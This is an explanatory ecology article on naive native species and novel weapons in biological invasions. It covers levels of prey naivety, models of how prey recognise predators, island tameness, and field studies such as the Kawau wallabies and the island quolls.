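# Naive native species and novel weapons in biological invasions

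## What are naive natives and novel weapons?

People have carried many species out of the regions where they evolved, some on purpose and some as stowaways in cargo and ballast water. Many of these arrivals die out or do little harm, but a few do enormous damage. One old explanation is that the local plants and animals had never encountered anything like them. A small, well-measured case comes from the coast of New Jersey, where hard clams live in the sediment of shallow bays and dig deeper when they smell a predator in the water. Around 1990 a new predator arrived, the Asian shore crab, which crushes and eats young clams.

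Papacostas and Freestone (2019), in *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success*, put single clams in tanks of sediment, with either one caged crab or none, and measured the clams' depth for a week. Clams dug deepest near a young blue crab, which is native. Near an Asian shore crab, they dug no deeper than clams in tanks without a crab. The researchers then let shore crabs hunt clams for 24 hours. The crabs ate twice as many clams at the depth the clams had chosen as when the researchers had buried them 2.3 centimetres down, the depth clams choose near a blue crab.

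The shore crab in New Jersey is an introduced species, one that people have carried, deliberately or not, outside its native range. Some papers call such species "alien", "exotic" or "non-native". The clam's failure to dig is an example of naivety, meaning that a native organism does not recognise, or does not respond effectively to, an enemy it has no experience of. The term describes a pair of species rather than the clam alone, because the same clam responds effectively to blue crabs.

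A novel weapon is a trait of an invader, usually a chemical, that harms natives because they have not evolved with it. The textbook candidate is diffuse knapweed, a plant introduced to North America that appears to poison nearby native grasses with chemicals it releases (allelopathy). "Naive native" and "novel weapon" describe the same mismatch, first from the native's side and then from the invader's. Saul, Jeschke and Heger (2013), in *The role of eco-evolutionary experience in invasion success*, argued that several well-known theories of invasion, including these two, depend on what they call eco-evolutionary experience, which is whatever a species has inherited or learned from past interactions that it can apply to a new one. Natives with little of this experience should be easy to invade.

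### Degrees of naivety

Biologists at first treated naivety as all or nothing. Many later papers instead divide it into three levels, following a short letter, Banks and Dickman (2007), *Alien predation and the effects of multiple levels of prey naiveté*. To illustrate the levels, suppose the only predators a scrubland rat has faced are hawks. Hawks hunt by sight, so the rat's defence is to freeze under the nearest bush, which works well. People then release foxes into the scrubland.

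At level 1 the rat does not recognise the fox as an enemy and goes on eating seeds while the fox walks up. At level 2 the rat recognises danger but responds in the wrong way. It freezes under a bush, and the fox, which hunts largely by smell, follows its scent and catches it. At level 3 the rat responds in the right way, by running for its burrow, but the fox is faster and catches it.

Some authors add a fourth type, over-response. The rat escapes, but then goes hungry because it stays underground for half the night whenever it smells a fox. Carthey and Blumstein (2018), in *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World*, count this as level 4 because the prey loses feeding time and other opportunities even when the predator never touches it.

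The New Jersey experiments contain an example of level 2 in which the invader is the naive party. Papacostas and Freestone exposed crabs to the smell of an adult blue crab, which eats smaller crabs. Asian shore crabs evidently noticed the smell, because they fed less. But they kept moving about, while young blue crabs and European green crabs, an older introduction, mostly sat still. Moving is risky because adult blue crabs see well and swim fast. When the researchers tethered crabs outdoors for a day, predators took every shore crab but only one green crab and one young blue crab. That trial is suggestive at best, since it used just 11 animals and a tether hinders a crab's escape. Still, the experiments are a useful caution against assuming that invaders are competent and natives helpless.

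Carthey and Blumstein use the levels to predict which native prey will survive. They expect prey that cannot tell a predator from a harmless animal to do worst, because prey must recognise a predator before any other defence can start. They expect prey that merely over-respond to do fairly well. They say these predictions need formal testing, and the ranking is open to some doubt. A level 1 rat that already runs well might need only one bad fright to learn what a fox smells like, while a level 3 rat might need longer legs, which it cannot gain by learning.

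### Inexperienced ancestors and inexperienced individuals

Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic (2015), in *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté*, distinguish two reasons an animal can lack experience with an enemy. It is evolutionarily naive if its ancestors never lived with the enemy, and ontogenetically naive if it has never met the enemy in its own lifetime, as happens to many animals bred in captivity. The invented rat is evolutionarily naive toward foxes. A related rat raised in a roofed zoo enclosure may be ontogenetically naive toward hawks, even though hawks hunted its ancestors for a million years.

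The distinction affects what can be done about the problem. The zoo rat may still have an inherited readiness to fear hawks, which a little experience would bring out. The wild rat has no inherited readiness to fear foxes, and many rats in its population may have to die before fox-wary ones predominate. An animal can have both problems, for example when conservationists breed a threatened marsupial behind a fence and release it among foxes. After enough generations behind the fence, a population can also lose its inherited defences, because defences that take time or energy tend to disappear once the danger that maintained them has gone (relaxed selection).

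Evolutionary naivety also covers more than behaviour. The kakapo, a New Zealand parrot that evolved without mammalian predators, cannot fly, nests on the ground and gives mating calls that are easy to locate. These traits would leave it vulnerable to stoats even if it recognised them as predators.

### A new arrival need not be novel

Novelty here refers to how different a non-native species is from those the natives know, not how recently it arrived. According to Ruland, Meltl and colleagues (2024), the central claim of the eco-evolutionary approach is that non-native species affect natives more strongly the more they differ from the species those natives coevolved with. A newcomer that hunts, smells and moves like a familiar enemy may trigger defences that already work. Ecologists use the term "predator archetype" for a set of predators against which the same defences work.

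Saul and colleagues proposed a simple way to put a number on this. Count the resident species that already make a living in the same way as the newcomer, and call the count N. The natives' experience with the newcomer is then

experience = 1 − 1/(N + 1)

The score is 0, the most novel case, when there is no similar resident species. It is 0.5 with one similar resident and 0.75 with three, so the first similar species raises the score much more than the third. The index is crude, as its inventors acknowledge. It treats all interactions as equally strong, and its value depends on how the ecologist draws the groups. One advantage is that it does not infer similarity from relatedness, which can mislead because unrelated animals often evolve the same habits and related ones often diverge.

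The red fox in Australia shows why the distinction is needed. Europeans introduced it more than 150 years ago, a short time in evolutionary terms, yet *Australian native mammals recognize and respond to alien predators*, which pooled 94 measured responses to predator cues, found that native mammals consistently recognise it as a predator. The likely reason, according to the study, is that they had already lived for thousands of years with the dingo, another member of the dog family.

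An invader cannot stay novel indefinitely, because prey that avoid extinction have to learn or adapt. *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?* uses this point to challenge the habit of treating alien status as permanent.

### Four kinds of case

Most research on naivety deals with prey that meet a new predator, but the same pattern occurs in other interactions. A native predator may meet poisonous prey. For example, a lizard that has always eaten frogs safely bites a cane toad, an introduced amphibian with toxins in its skin, and dies. A native plant may meet a chemical from a neighbour's roots or leaves that none of its old neighbours produced. A host may meet a pathogen new to its kind, and Saul and Jeschke (2015), in *Eco-evolutionary experience in novel species interactions*, explicitly include emerging pathogens among the novel organisms their approach should cover. In all four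 cases, past enemies or food shaped the native's defences and habits, and the native is harmed because these don't protect it from the newcomer.

Unlike the clam, which lacks caution about predators, the lizard attacks the invader and lacks caution about what it eats. Its habit of eating animals shaped like frogs served it well until the toads arrived.

The parallel is looser for plants and pathogens because "recognise" is harder to apply in these cases. An animal that recognises a predator senses a cue and changes its behaviour. Plants can detect chemicals and switch on defences, and immune systems detect molecules that mark an infection, but a grass has no equivalent of freezing when it should have run. Levels 1 and 2 therefore fit these cases awkwardly. Level 3 fits better, because one can always ask whether a defence works. Over-response also has a fair counterpart, since an immune reaction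 can injure the body it protects. Ontogenetic naivety has one too, since a vertebrate's immune system keeps a memory of past infections, and a person who has never had measles lacks memory of that infection.

Even among animals, some defences don't depend on recognising the enemy. *Naïveté in novel ecological interactions* (Carthey and Banks, 2014) discusses defences built into the body as an example. A thick shell can stop a crab whether or not its owner has noticed the crab. Many plant defences also work without recognition. *Predator–prey naïveté, antipredator behavior, and the ecology of predator invasions* (Sih, Bolnick and colleagues, 2010) compares naive prey to plants that may lack defences against newly arrived livestock because they grow in places that never had large grazers.

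### When is naivety to blame?

The collapse of a native population after an invader arrives does not show that the population was naive. Introduced predators often reach very high densities. Moseby and colleagues list several reasons, including that the predators may have left behind the larger predators, competitors and parasites that limited their numbers at home, and that they may live off an abundant prey species while they wipe out a rare one. Enough foxes will wipe out even prey that respond to them appropriately. Habitat loss and climate change can also cause the decline or add to it. Sih and colleagues noted in 2010 that few studies of the damage done by introduced predators recorded how the prey behaved, so many claims about naivety were inferred from prey losses.

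Moseby and colleagues answer the argument from density by pointing to a number of cases in which a single cat or fox, or a handful of them, ruined an attempt to return threatened mammals to the wild, even where managers had greatly reduced predator numbers. So the outcome of each encounter must matter, as well as the number of encounters. This is a good point, but it doesn't prove naivety, because an exceptionally skilled hunter could do the same to wary prey.

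To blame naivety with any confidence, a study needs to establish three things:

1. The natives respond poorly to the newcomer, compared with how they respond to a familiar enemy and to something harmless.
2. The poor response costs lives. Prey that behave differently from one another but die at the same rate are not dying of naivety.
3. Natives with experience of the newcomer, whether inherited or learned, do better than natives without it.

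The clam study does well on the first two. The clams ignored the shore crab but dug in response to the blue crab, and by setting the depth of some clams by hand, the researchers showed that shallow digging itself led to more deaths. The study is weaker on the third because it compares one group of clams across several crabs, when the ideal comparison would be between clams from long-invaded bays and clams from bays the shore crab has not reached. Crab size is also a confounder. The shore crabs in the digging experiment averaged about 26 millimetres across and the young blue crabs about 69, so the clams may have been responding to a stronger smell rather than a more familiar one. Papacostas and Freestone acknowledge that they cannot separate the two.

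Comparing populations comes closer to meeting the third requirement. *Predator Experience Shapes Behaviour*, for example, compares stone wētā, large flightless insects of New Zealand, from places with and without the weka, a native bird that preys on them. Such comparisons are also imperfect, because two places usually differ in more than their predators.

### How biologists measure wariness

Field biologists use a few indirect measures of fear in animals such as wallabies. One is flight initiation distance, which is how close a threat comes before the animal flees. Typically a researcher walks toward the animal at a steady pace and records the distance between them when it bolts. Other things being equal, an animal that lets a person come within two metres is less wary than one that runs at thirty, but distance to cover and habituation to people also affect the result and often differ between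 animals.

Giving-up density is the amount of food an animal leaves behind when it stops feeding. To measure it, a researcher mixes a known quantity of seed into a tray of sand and leaves it out overnight. As the animal eats, the remaining seeds get harder to find, and it stops when the next seed is not worth the effort and danger of staying. More food left indicates more perceived danger. If a rat leaves 20 seeds in a plain tray and 45 in a tray that smells of fox, the smell has frightened it. If it leaves 20 in both, the rat may be naive, or it may not use smell to judge danger. Sih and colleagues point out that for rodents the amount of cover can be a better guide to risk than a particular predator's urine. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher needs a third tray with the scent of a predator the rat is known to fear.

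Single studies of this kind are small and often disagree. A meta-analysis combines them by converting each result into an effect size, a standardised measure of how large an effect is. One common version divides the difference between two groups by the spread within them. If animals flee at 12 metres from a familiar predator and at 8 from a new one, and individuals typically vary by about 4 metres, the effect size is 1. This allows results measured in different units, such as seeds and metres, to be compared. The analyst then averages across studies, gives more weight to the more precise ones, and checks how much the results vary. The conclusions are limited to what the original studies measured. The 94 Australian responses were to predator cues, so they are good evidence that native mammals notice foxes, but they do not show whether noticing a fox keeps a small mammal alive.

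## Why does an animal fail to recognise a predator it has never met?

An animal must distinguish a fox's smell, shape or footfall from harmless cues before it can flee. Prey usually recognise native predators because selection and learning have had time to link particular cues to danger. When they first meet a new predator, some prey respond well and others carry on feeding. Carthey and Blumstein gathered eight hypotheses about when prey recognise a predator and arranged them in a decision tree.

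Whether prey recognise a new predator depends largely on how specific a cue they rely on. A fish that flees only from the smell of one local predator avoids false alarms, but it won't recognise a newcomer that smells different. A fish that flees whenever it smells chemicals from injured fish will respond to any predator whose feeding releases them, but it will also hide when a fish has been hurt by accident. Sih and colleagues expect prey to rely on specific cues if they can escape at the last second or if their food is scarce and far from cover, and on general cues if they rarely survive an attack.

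### Resemblance to a familiar enemy

In 2006 the ecologists Cox and Lima proposed that prey will be naive toward a new predator that belongs to an unfamiliar archetype. If a foreign hawk hunts the way local hawks do, freezing under a bush should work against it too. Cox and Lima used the idea to explain why introduced predators do so much damage on islands and in fresh water, where prey have faced a narrower range of predators than prey on continents.

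Archetypes group predators by which defences work against them, so the claim that prey cope with new predators of a familiar archetype is close to true by definition. It becomes a prediction only if somebody sorts the predators beforehand. Cox and Lima suggested using taxonomic families, such as the dog family and the cat family, as a practical stand-in for archetypes.

Taxonomic family may be too coarse a category for predicting which predators an animal will recognise. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* describes skinks (small lizards) that avoided introduced black rats on an island where Pacific rats had lived for about 3,000 years, possibly because experience with Pacific rats had prepared them. But *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* describes skinks that responded to the odour of Pacific rats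 but not to that of black rats (also called ship rats), even though the two species belong to the same genus.

### General signs of danger

Prey might instead respond to features that most predators share. Carthey and Blumstein call these features "labels". Possible examples include large forward-facing eyes, a big, fast-moving body (among fish) and the sulphurous smell of digested meat. A rat that feared that smell would fear a fox the first time it met one, even if its ancestors had known only hawks.

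There is some evidence that meat-eaters share a smell. The urine of several carnivores is rich in 2-phenylethylamine, which rats and mice avoid even if they have never met a predator. However, Carthey, Bucknall and colleagues (2017), in *Novel predators emit novel cues*, point out that none of the compounds proposed so far has frightened every prey species tested. They also checked whether the predators people brought to Australia smell like the native ones. They collected urine, droppings and used bedding from placental predators (dingoes, dogs, foxes and cats) and marsupial predators (quolls and Tasmanian devils), and measured the mixture of airborne chemicals above each sample.

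The two groups differed in all three kinds of sample, although fox and devil droppings did not differ measurably from each other. On a scale from 0 (no difference between groups) to 1 (complete separation), urine scored 0.54, droppings 0.37 and bedding 0.24. No single chemical accounted for more than 2.6% of the difference between any two groups. So a fox may not smell like a predator to an Australian marsupial. The study can't show whether this is true, because it tested no prey, and two very different mixtures can still share an ingredient that frightens prey.

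Tests on live prey can also be hard to interpret. Banks found in 1998 that wild Australian bush rats entered traps scented with fox droppings as readily as clean traps, and he concluded that they were naive. *Are single odorous components of a predator sufficient to elicit defensive behaviors* suggests that a rat may instead enter a trap to investigate the smell, or bolt into it when startled, so a capture doesn't prove that the rat was unafraid.

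Some animals fear anything new, which protects them from new predators they don't recognise as predators. In *Repeatable aversion across threat types is linked with life-history traits*, great tits responded similarly to a predator cue and an unfamiliar object. Fear of novelty may depend on experience. In *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish*, Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues (2024) found that fish from a high-risk background feared an unfamiliar odour, while those from a low-risk background did not.

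### Keeping, losing and recovering a defence

Under the multipredator hypothesis, prey still recognise a predator that returns long after dying out locally, provided other predators remained. An animal hunted by both eagles and foxes gains little from recognising only one of them, so selection should favour linked defences against both. Continued hunting by eagles would then preserve the animal's fear of foxes after the foxes had gone. Tammar wallabies, a small kind of kangaroo, fit this pattern. They kept their ability to respond to mammalian predators on islands that had other kinds of predators, but lost it on islands with none.

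Relaxed selection causes the loss of predator recognition, since vigilance takes time away from feeding, and sense organs and brain tissue use energy. Recognition can disappear within 130 years of isolation, according to *Using effect size benchmarks*.

A defence can lie dormant until experience brings it out, a state between keeping and losing it that Carthey and Blumstein call a recoverable template. The zoo rat's inherited fear of hawks would be an example. Elk in Yellowstone National Park became wary again soon after wolves returned. Discover's *How Do Animals Know What Their Predators Are?* reports that when the biologist Joel Berger played recorded wolf sounds to moose, mothers that had lost calves to wolves were more vigilant than mothers that had lost calves in other ways. But a recoverable template is hard to distinguish from ordinary fast learning. A fair test would compare how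 quickly moose learn to fear wolves with how quickly they learn to fear an equally dangerous animal that their ancestors never met.

Prey can also gain recognition from scratch, through learning or through evolution over a few generations, which Carthey and Blumstein group as "rapid change". In *Acquired predator recognition via epidermal alarm cues but not dietary alarm cues*, pupfish from isolated desert waters did not recognise the odour of bass, a predatory fish. They learned to fear it after smelling it together with the chemicals that injured pupfish release from their skin. Another desert fish, the Pahrump poolfish, doesn't respond to these chemicals from its own species, so it presumably can't learn about predators this way.

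### Two newcomers in the decision tree

Carthey and Blumstein's tree starts with the prey's history with the particular predator, then covers its experience with other predators. The scrubland rat, whose only predators have been hawks, would face two new ones if people released a foreign hawk and a fox.

The rat has no history with either predator, so both start on the same branch of the decision tree. The next questions are whether the rat's ancestors lived with any predators and whether the newcomer resembles one of them in archetype. For the foreign hawk, both answers are yes. The tree therefore predicts that the rat will recognise the hawk and respond effectively, and it gives the population a "good" or "very good" prognosis. The main danger is that the rats hide for too long.

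The fox does not resemble a hawk, so the next question in the decision tree is whether its cues include a general sign of a predator, such as the smell of digested meat. If they don't, the rat fails to recognise the fox and the prognosis is "very poor", meaning a likely decline to extinction. If they do, the rat senses danger but may still freeze as it would for a hawk, and the prognosis ranges from "very good" to "poor". If the rat population survives for a while, a different branch of the tree applies, and the outcome depends on whether the rats have had time to learn or evolve.

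Seven of the tree's 11 routes end in recognition, but the prognosis differs among them. A rat that responds to a vague sign of danger has a worse prognosis than one that knows the archetype, so a biologist who shows that rats can tell fox odour from a harmless smell still has to find out why they can.

The tree's branches are harder to separate than the diagram suggests. Carthey and Blumstein use the Yellowstone elk to illustrate recoverable templates, a route meant for prey with no recent experience of any predator. Yet bears, which kill elk calves, never left Yellowstone, so the tree's questions should place the elk on the multipredator route, where prey need no reminder. Carthey and Blumstein accept that the mechanisms can overlap and that nobody can yet say in practice how long a "medium" period without predators is. For now the tree is more useful for organising hypotheses than for forecasting,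 but Anton, Geraldi and colleagues (2020) have tested some of the same influences by pooling studies from around the world in *Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators*.

### Recognition as a decision under uncertainty

Most cues are ambiguous, although the tree treats recognition as a yes or a no. A rustle may be a fox or the wind. Signal detection theory analyses such decisions mathematically by weighing two errors against each other, fleeing from nothing and ignoring a real predator. Animals needn't calculate anything for the theory to apply, since selection and learning can produce habits close to the best response.

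Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, give the standard rule for an animal that must either flee or go on feeding. Rearranged, it is to flee when

posterior odds of danger > cost of a needless flight ÷ cost of ignoring a real predator

The posterior odds are the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety once the animal has sensed the cue. They equal the prior odds (the odds before the cue) multiplied by how many times more likely the cue is when a predator is present than when none is.

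Suppose ignoring a predator does an animal 50 times as much harm as fleeing needlessly. The animal then does better to flee when the odds that a predator is near exceed 1 to 50, a probability of about 2%. Two animals hear the same rustle, which is five times as likely if a predator is near as if none is.

- The first animal lives where predators are rare, and its prior is 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. The rustle raises the odds to 5 to 999, a probability of about 0.5%. It stays.
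- The second lives among predators and has a prior of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The rustle raises them to 5 to 19, a probability of about 21%. It flees.

The two animals hear equally well and give the rustle the same weight. The first would run only after a cue that is about 20 times more likely when there is danger than when there is not.

An animal can fail to flee because a long period without predators has lowered its prior expectation of danger so far that ordinary cues don't alarm it, or because it gives the cue itself no weight. If nothing in a rat's history connects the smell of fox with danger, the smell doesn't change the rat's estimate of the odds of danger, and it goes on eating. Archetypes, labels and learning all give a newcomer's cues some weight.

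At 5%, however, the second animal was already past the 2% threshold before it heard anything, so under the rule it would hide until something reassured it. An animal that did this all day would starve. Trimmer and colleagues argue that the standard theory goes wrong because it treats each decision as if it were the only one. In their model an animal uses one unit of energy per period, gains two units if it feeds, starves at zero and breeds when it reaches ten. When they raised the chance of danger from 5% to 20% per period, the best strategy was to demand stronger evidence before fleeing, because hiding only puts off a meal that will be just as dangerous later. If danger comes and goes, waiting brings a safer time to feed, and the standard result can return. When they added deaths that hiding can't prevent, such as deaths from disease, the best level of wariness first rose and then fell as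 predators became more common.

A dangerous past doesn't reliably produce wary prey. Ehlman, Trimmer and Sih (2019) modelled responses to introduced predators in *Prey Responses to Exotic Predators*. As expected, prey in the model responded poorly to predators unlike those they knew. A history with more abundant or more diverse native predators could reduce the harm from a newcomer, but under some conditions increased it. Prey could also be more vulnerable if they had evolved where danger and safety were easy to tell apart.

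A simplified calculation, which leaves out energy reserves, suggests why. It scores each cue by how alarming it is, and harmless cues have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As before, the prior probability of a predator is 5%, and failing to flee from one is 50 times as harmful as fleeing needlessly. If native predators average 2, their cues overlap a good deal with harmless ones, and the best cut-off for fleeing is about 0.5. If they average 4, there is little overlap and the best cut-off is about 1.8. When a new predator arrives whose cues average 1, prey with the lower cut-off flee from it 69% of the time, and prey with the higher cut-off only 22%. The lower cut-off also makes prey flee from 30% of harmless cues, compared with 4% for the higher one.

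Over-responding to a harmless newcomer can do an animal serious harm. Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017), in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, modelled harmless newcomers that look dangerous, such as ecotourists. In their model, the visitors killed no animals and none starved, but more animals died because repeated flight ran down their energy reserves and hunger then forced them to feed while real predators were about. Carthey and Blumstein assume that over-response is the mildest kind of naivety, and this model gives some reason to doubt that.

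### Why isn't the invader equally naive?

Foxes and bandicoots, a group of small digging marsupials, had no shared history when foxes reached Australia. Sih and colleagues asked why the predator should have the advantage if both sides are naive. Part of their answer is that it doesn't always, since some introduced predators never establish themselves. Ecologists mostly study the ones that do, which probably makes invaders look better prepared than they usually are.

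In *Deadly intentions*, Bytheway, Price and Banks (2016) tested how wild foxes react to the smell of prey they have never met. The foxes lived in inland Victoria, more than 300 kilometres from the nearest record of a bandicoot. The researchers pegged clean towels beside strips of raked sand until the foxes lost interest in them. They then put out towels that smelled of long-nosed bandicoot, black rat or nothing, and checked the sand for footprints each day. After two nights, foxes had investigated more than 80% of the bandicoot plots, 17% of the rat plots and 20% of the plots with clean towels. The samples were small (7, 12 and 10 plots), and a fox can easily cover the 500 metres or so between plots, so a few curious animals may account for much of the result.

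Bytheway and colleagues attribute the foxes' interest to how little they lose by investigating. A fox that sniffs at something strange loses a few seconds and may gain a meal, whereas a bandicoot that hides from every strange smell keeps losing time to feed. This can't be the whole explanation, because death is far worse than a missed meal, so prey should be very jumpy if only the consequences mattered. The rest is probably explained by prior odds, since most new smells are harmless to a bandicoot, while the smell of an unfamiliar small mammal very likely means food to a fox.

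The foxes' indifference to rats is harder to explain, because rats don't normally live in that area either, so both smells should have been new to them. Bytheway and colleagues suggest that the foxes may have recognised rats as difficult prey, because the two species lived together for thousands of years before either reached Australia. If that is right, the foxes were not simply attracted to whatever was new.

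Curiosity is also low-risk only as long as the new food is safe. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (Pollack, Munson and colleagues, 2022) extended signal detection theory to animals that can approach, avoid or ignore something unfamiliar. When a lizard meets its first cane toad, approaching it is the fatal choice.

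## How do island animals lose their fear of predators?

On the Galápagos Islands in 1835, Charles Darwin pushed a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun. Animals on remote islands often let people come this close, and biologists call this island tameness. Darwin thought these animals had lost the habit of fleeing because predators were rare or absent. For more than 170 years, the evidence for his idea was mostly anecdotes and studies of one or a few species.

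Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014), in *Island tameness*, made the first broad comparison. They gathered published flight initiation distances for 66 kinds of lizard, 25 from islands. They excluded populations accustomed to people and allowed for body length and the researcher's walking speed, because lizards flee sooner if they are large or approached quickly.

Island lizards let people come closer than mainland lizards did, and flight distance shrank as distance from the mainland grew. This trend also held among the island lizards alone. For them, distance from the mainland, body length and walking speed together accounted for 65% of the variation in flight distance. Island size had no detectable effect, but 25 lizards is a small sample for detecting one.

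Wariness in lizards seems to follow local conditions more than ancestry. Cooper and colleagues checked whether island lizards might be less wary because naturally bold families happen to be good at colonising islands. Adding the lizards' family tree to the statistical models made them fit worse, and once the other factors were accounted for, close relatives were no more alike in wariness than distant ones.

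The comparison doesn't show that a lack of predators causes tameness, because Cooper and colleagues did not measure predation. More direct evidence comes from Spain's Balearic Islands, where Cooper and Pérez-Mellado (2012) studied two related lizards. In one of them, flight distance was longer on islets with more predation.

Not all island animals lose their fear. Living on an island does not make an animal tame if something there still hunts or harasses it. In *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards*, 58% of lizards on seven islands escaped when researchers chased them, compared with 14% on the neighbouring peninsula. The paper's subtitle raises the possibility that specimen collectors had taken too many of the island lizards, which might have left the survivors warier. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* describes an unusually defensive island population of rattlesnakes.

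### Why lose a useful defence?

Island animals lose their fear partly through relaxed selection, because vigilance and flight use time and energy even where there are no predators. Blumstein (2002), in *Moving to suburbia*, compares this to leaving a dangerous inner city for the suburbs, where burdensome precautions are no longer worth taking.

A population can also lose a defence without any genetic change. Some animals learn to fear a predator by meeting it or by watching others of their kind react to it. On an island without predators the young can do neither, so a learned fear may disappear in the first generation born there. A more "hard-wired" defence may persist for tens to hundreds of thousands of years, according to *A Test of the Multi-Predator Hypothesis* (Blumstein, Daniel and Springett, 2004). If predators arrive later, animals may quickly recover a learned fear, but a population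 that has lost an inherited one may not get it back.

Biologists can't yet predict how long a given defence will last. Blumstein (2006) noted that traits that greatly reduce fitness seem to disappear quickly, while some antipredator behaviour survives thousands of years of isolation, and that no model adequately explained this variation.

### Unafraid of people, afraid of hawks

Flight distances in these studies measure tameness toward people, because a biologist walks toward the animal in place of a predator. An animal that ignores people may still recognise its natural enemies. *Tame yet stressed*, from the Natural History Museum of the University of Zurich, explains that Galápagos animals flee from native hawks and snakes, but not from people or from introduced dogs and cats. Vitousek, Romero and colleagues (2010), in *Island tameness: an altered cardiovascular stress response in Galápagos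 marine iguanas*, found that the iguanas' hearts sped up in response to a native hawk but not in response to people.

An animal can also fail to recognise a predator for reasons unrelated to how it treats people. *From tameness to wariness* tested three populations of a native Balearic lizard with the scent of snakes. All three reacted to the scents the same way they reacted to an odourless control, whether predation on them was heavy or light. The lizards had either lost the ability to recognise snakes by smell or never had it. Measuring how close a person can get to such a lizard would not reveal this inability.

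### Wallabies without predators for 130 years

In the nineteenth century, people took tammar wallabies, which weigh about as much as a large cat, from the South Australian mainland to Kawau Island in New Zealand, where almost nothing hunted them. People later moved some of their descendants to Rotorua, on the North Island. Blumstein, Daniel and Springett compared the New Zealand wallabies with three Australian populations that still had predators.

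The researchers first measured the group-size effect. In many species, an animal in a larger group spends less time looking around and more time eating, because others are also keeping watch. The researchers filmed wallabies feeding at night and counted how many others were within ten metres of each one.

| Population | Predators present | Observations | Group-size effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutanning, Western Australia | Mammals, birds and reptiles | 104 | Yes |
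| Garden Island, Western Australia | Birds and reptiles | 136 | Yes |
| Kangaroo Island, South Australia | Birds | 141 | Yes |
| Rotorua, New Zealand | None | 61 | No |

This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Only one population was predator-free, and it supplied the fewest observations. A direct test of whether the effect differed between populations narrowly missed statistical significance (p-values of 0.052 and 0.058, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Pest controllers had also just poisoned and shot many of the Rotorua wallabies. This might have made the survivors warier, but it also thinned the population and may have changed how the animals fed together.

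The second measure was whether the wallabies recognized predators. The researchers caught 15 wallabies on Kawau Island and let each one eat grated carrot in an arena. Then a cart suddenly appeared from behind a curtain, carrying a stuffed cat, a stuffed fox, a stuffed wallaby, a foam model of a thylacine (an extinct, wolf-like marsupial) or nothing. Only the thylacine disturbed the wallabies significantly more than the empty cart did, so they did not treat the cat as a predator.

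Blumstein and colleagues think these wallabies had kept only a crude fear of large things, because the thylacine was the biggest object and the cat the smallest animal. The wallabies may instead have inherited a specific fear of thylacines, which lived on the Australian mainland until 2,000 to 3,000 years ago.

### Did eagles keep wallabies afraid of foxes?

Tammar wallabies on Kangaroo Island had lived without mammalian predators for 9,500 years but still faced wedge-tailed eagles, and in an earlier experiment they recognised both the fox and the cat. The Kawau wallabies, which had no predators at all, lost most of this ability in about 130 years. As the multipredator hypothesis predicts, living with eagles seems to have preserved the Kangaroo Island wallabies' fear of foxes.

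Eagle attacks might prime a young wallaby to fear other animals, in which case the fear would come from experience instead of selection. Blumstein and colleagues cite squirrel monkeys as a parallel. Among monkeys that had never seen a snake, only those raised with live, moving food feared snakes.

The comparison assumes that the ancestors of the New Zealand wallabies recognised predators at least as well as Kangaroo Island wallabies do. This is reasonable, as those ancestors came from a mainland with many predators, but nobody can check it because that mainland population died out. A later paper, Blumstein et al. (2009), describes the support from kangaroos and wallabies as provisional.

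*What Need for Speed?* measured how fast lizards from different Greek islands could sprint. The lizards were slowest on islands with no predators, fastest on islands with mammals such as cats, and in between on islands with only other kinds of predator. This partial test fits the idea that any predator helps to maintain a defence. The intermediate speeds also suggest that having only some kinds of predator may maintain only part of it.

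### Thirteen generations of island quolls

The northern quoll is a spotted, kitten-sized marsupial that hunts small animals. Cane toads poison quolls that try to eat them, so in 2003 conservationists moved some quolls to toad-free islands off northern Australia. The islands also had no dingoes or feral cats, the quolls' main predators on the mainland.

Jolly, Webb and Phillips (2018), in *The perils of paradise*, later tested whether the island quolls still feared those predators. Each quoll could reach food only by pushing its snout through a hole in a box, and the researchers lined some of the holes with cat or dingo fur. Mainland quolls avoided the predators' scents, but island quolls no longer did after just 13 generations on the island.

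The researchers also tested young born in captivity. The offspring of mainland quolls avoided the scents despite growing up away from predators, so mainland quolls probably inherit the aversion. Its absence in island quolls therefore looks like an evolutionary change rather than a lack of experience with predators. Natural selection may not fully explain the change, because the quolls that founded the island population could by chance have been bolder than average.

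In 2015, conservationists took 29 quolls from one of the islands and released them in Kakadu National Park on the mainland (Jolly, Kelly and colleagues 2018, *Out of the frying pan*). They had trained 22 of the quolls to avoid toads. Toads killed almost all of the seven untrained quolls within three days. The trained quolls lived longer, and some mated, but dingoes killed many of them, even though all 29 quolls had received some basic predator training.

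The lost aversion may have contributed to these deaths, but the release could not show this because it included no mainland-born quolls for comparison. Dingoes had killed many quolls in Kakadu in the past, and fires may have made hunting easier by removing cover.

### What experience gives back to marine iguanas

Marine iguanas on the Galápagos had almost no predators for 5 to 15 million years, until cats and dogs reached some of the islands about 150 years ago. *Tameness and stress physiology in a predator-naive island species* (Rödl, Berger and colleagues, 2006) used the differences between islands to study how much fear the iguanas could recover.

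A researcher approached an iguana, recorded how close it let them come, and then chased it for 15 minutes, letting it move off a short way each time. The team then caught the animal and measured corticosterone, a stress hormone, in its blood. The Max Planck Society's press release, *Too mellow for our predatory world* (2006), describes how the responses differed:

- Iguanas with no experience of predators let a person come within one or two metres. Even sustained chasing did not raise their stress hormone.
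- Where the danger was intermediate, chasing alone had no effect on the hormone, but capture raised it. Iguanas that the researchers had already caught once fled from farther away the next time.
- Where cats and dogs were a serious threat, the hormone rose as soon as the chase began.

So millions of years of safety had not destroyed the stress response, and experience quickly restored it. The iguanas' behaviour changed much less. Even after experience, their wariness was about a tenth of what they would need to escape cats and dogs, according to Rödl and colleagues. The researchers caught the same animals up to six times in four weeks.

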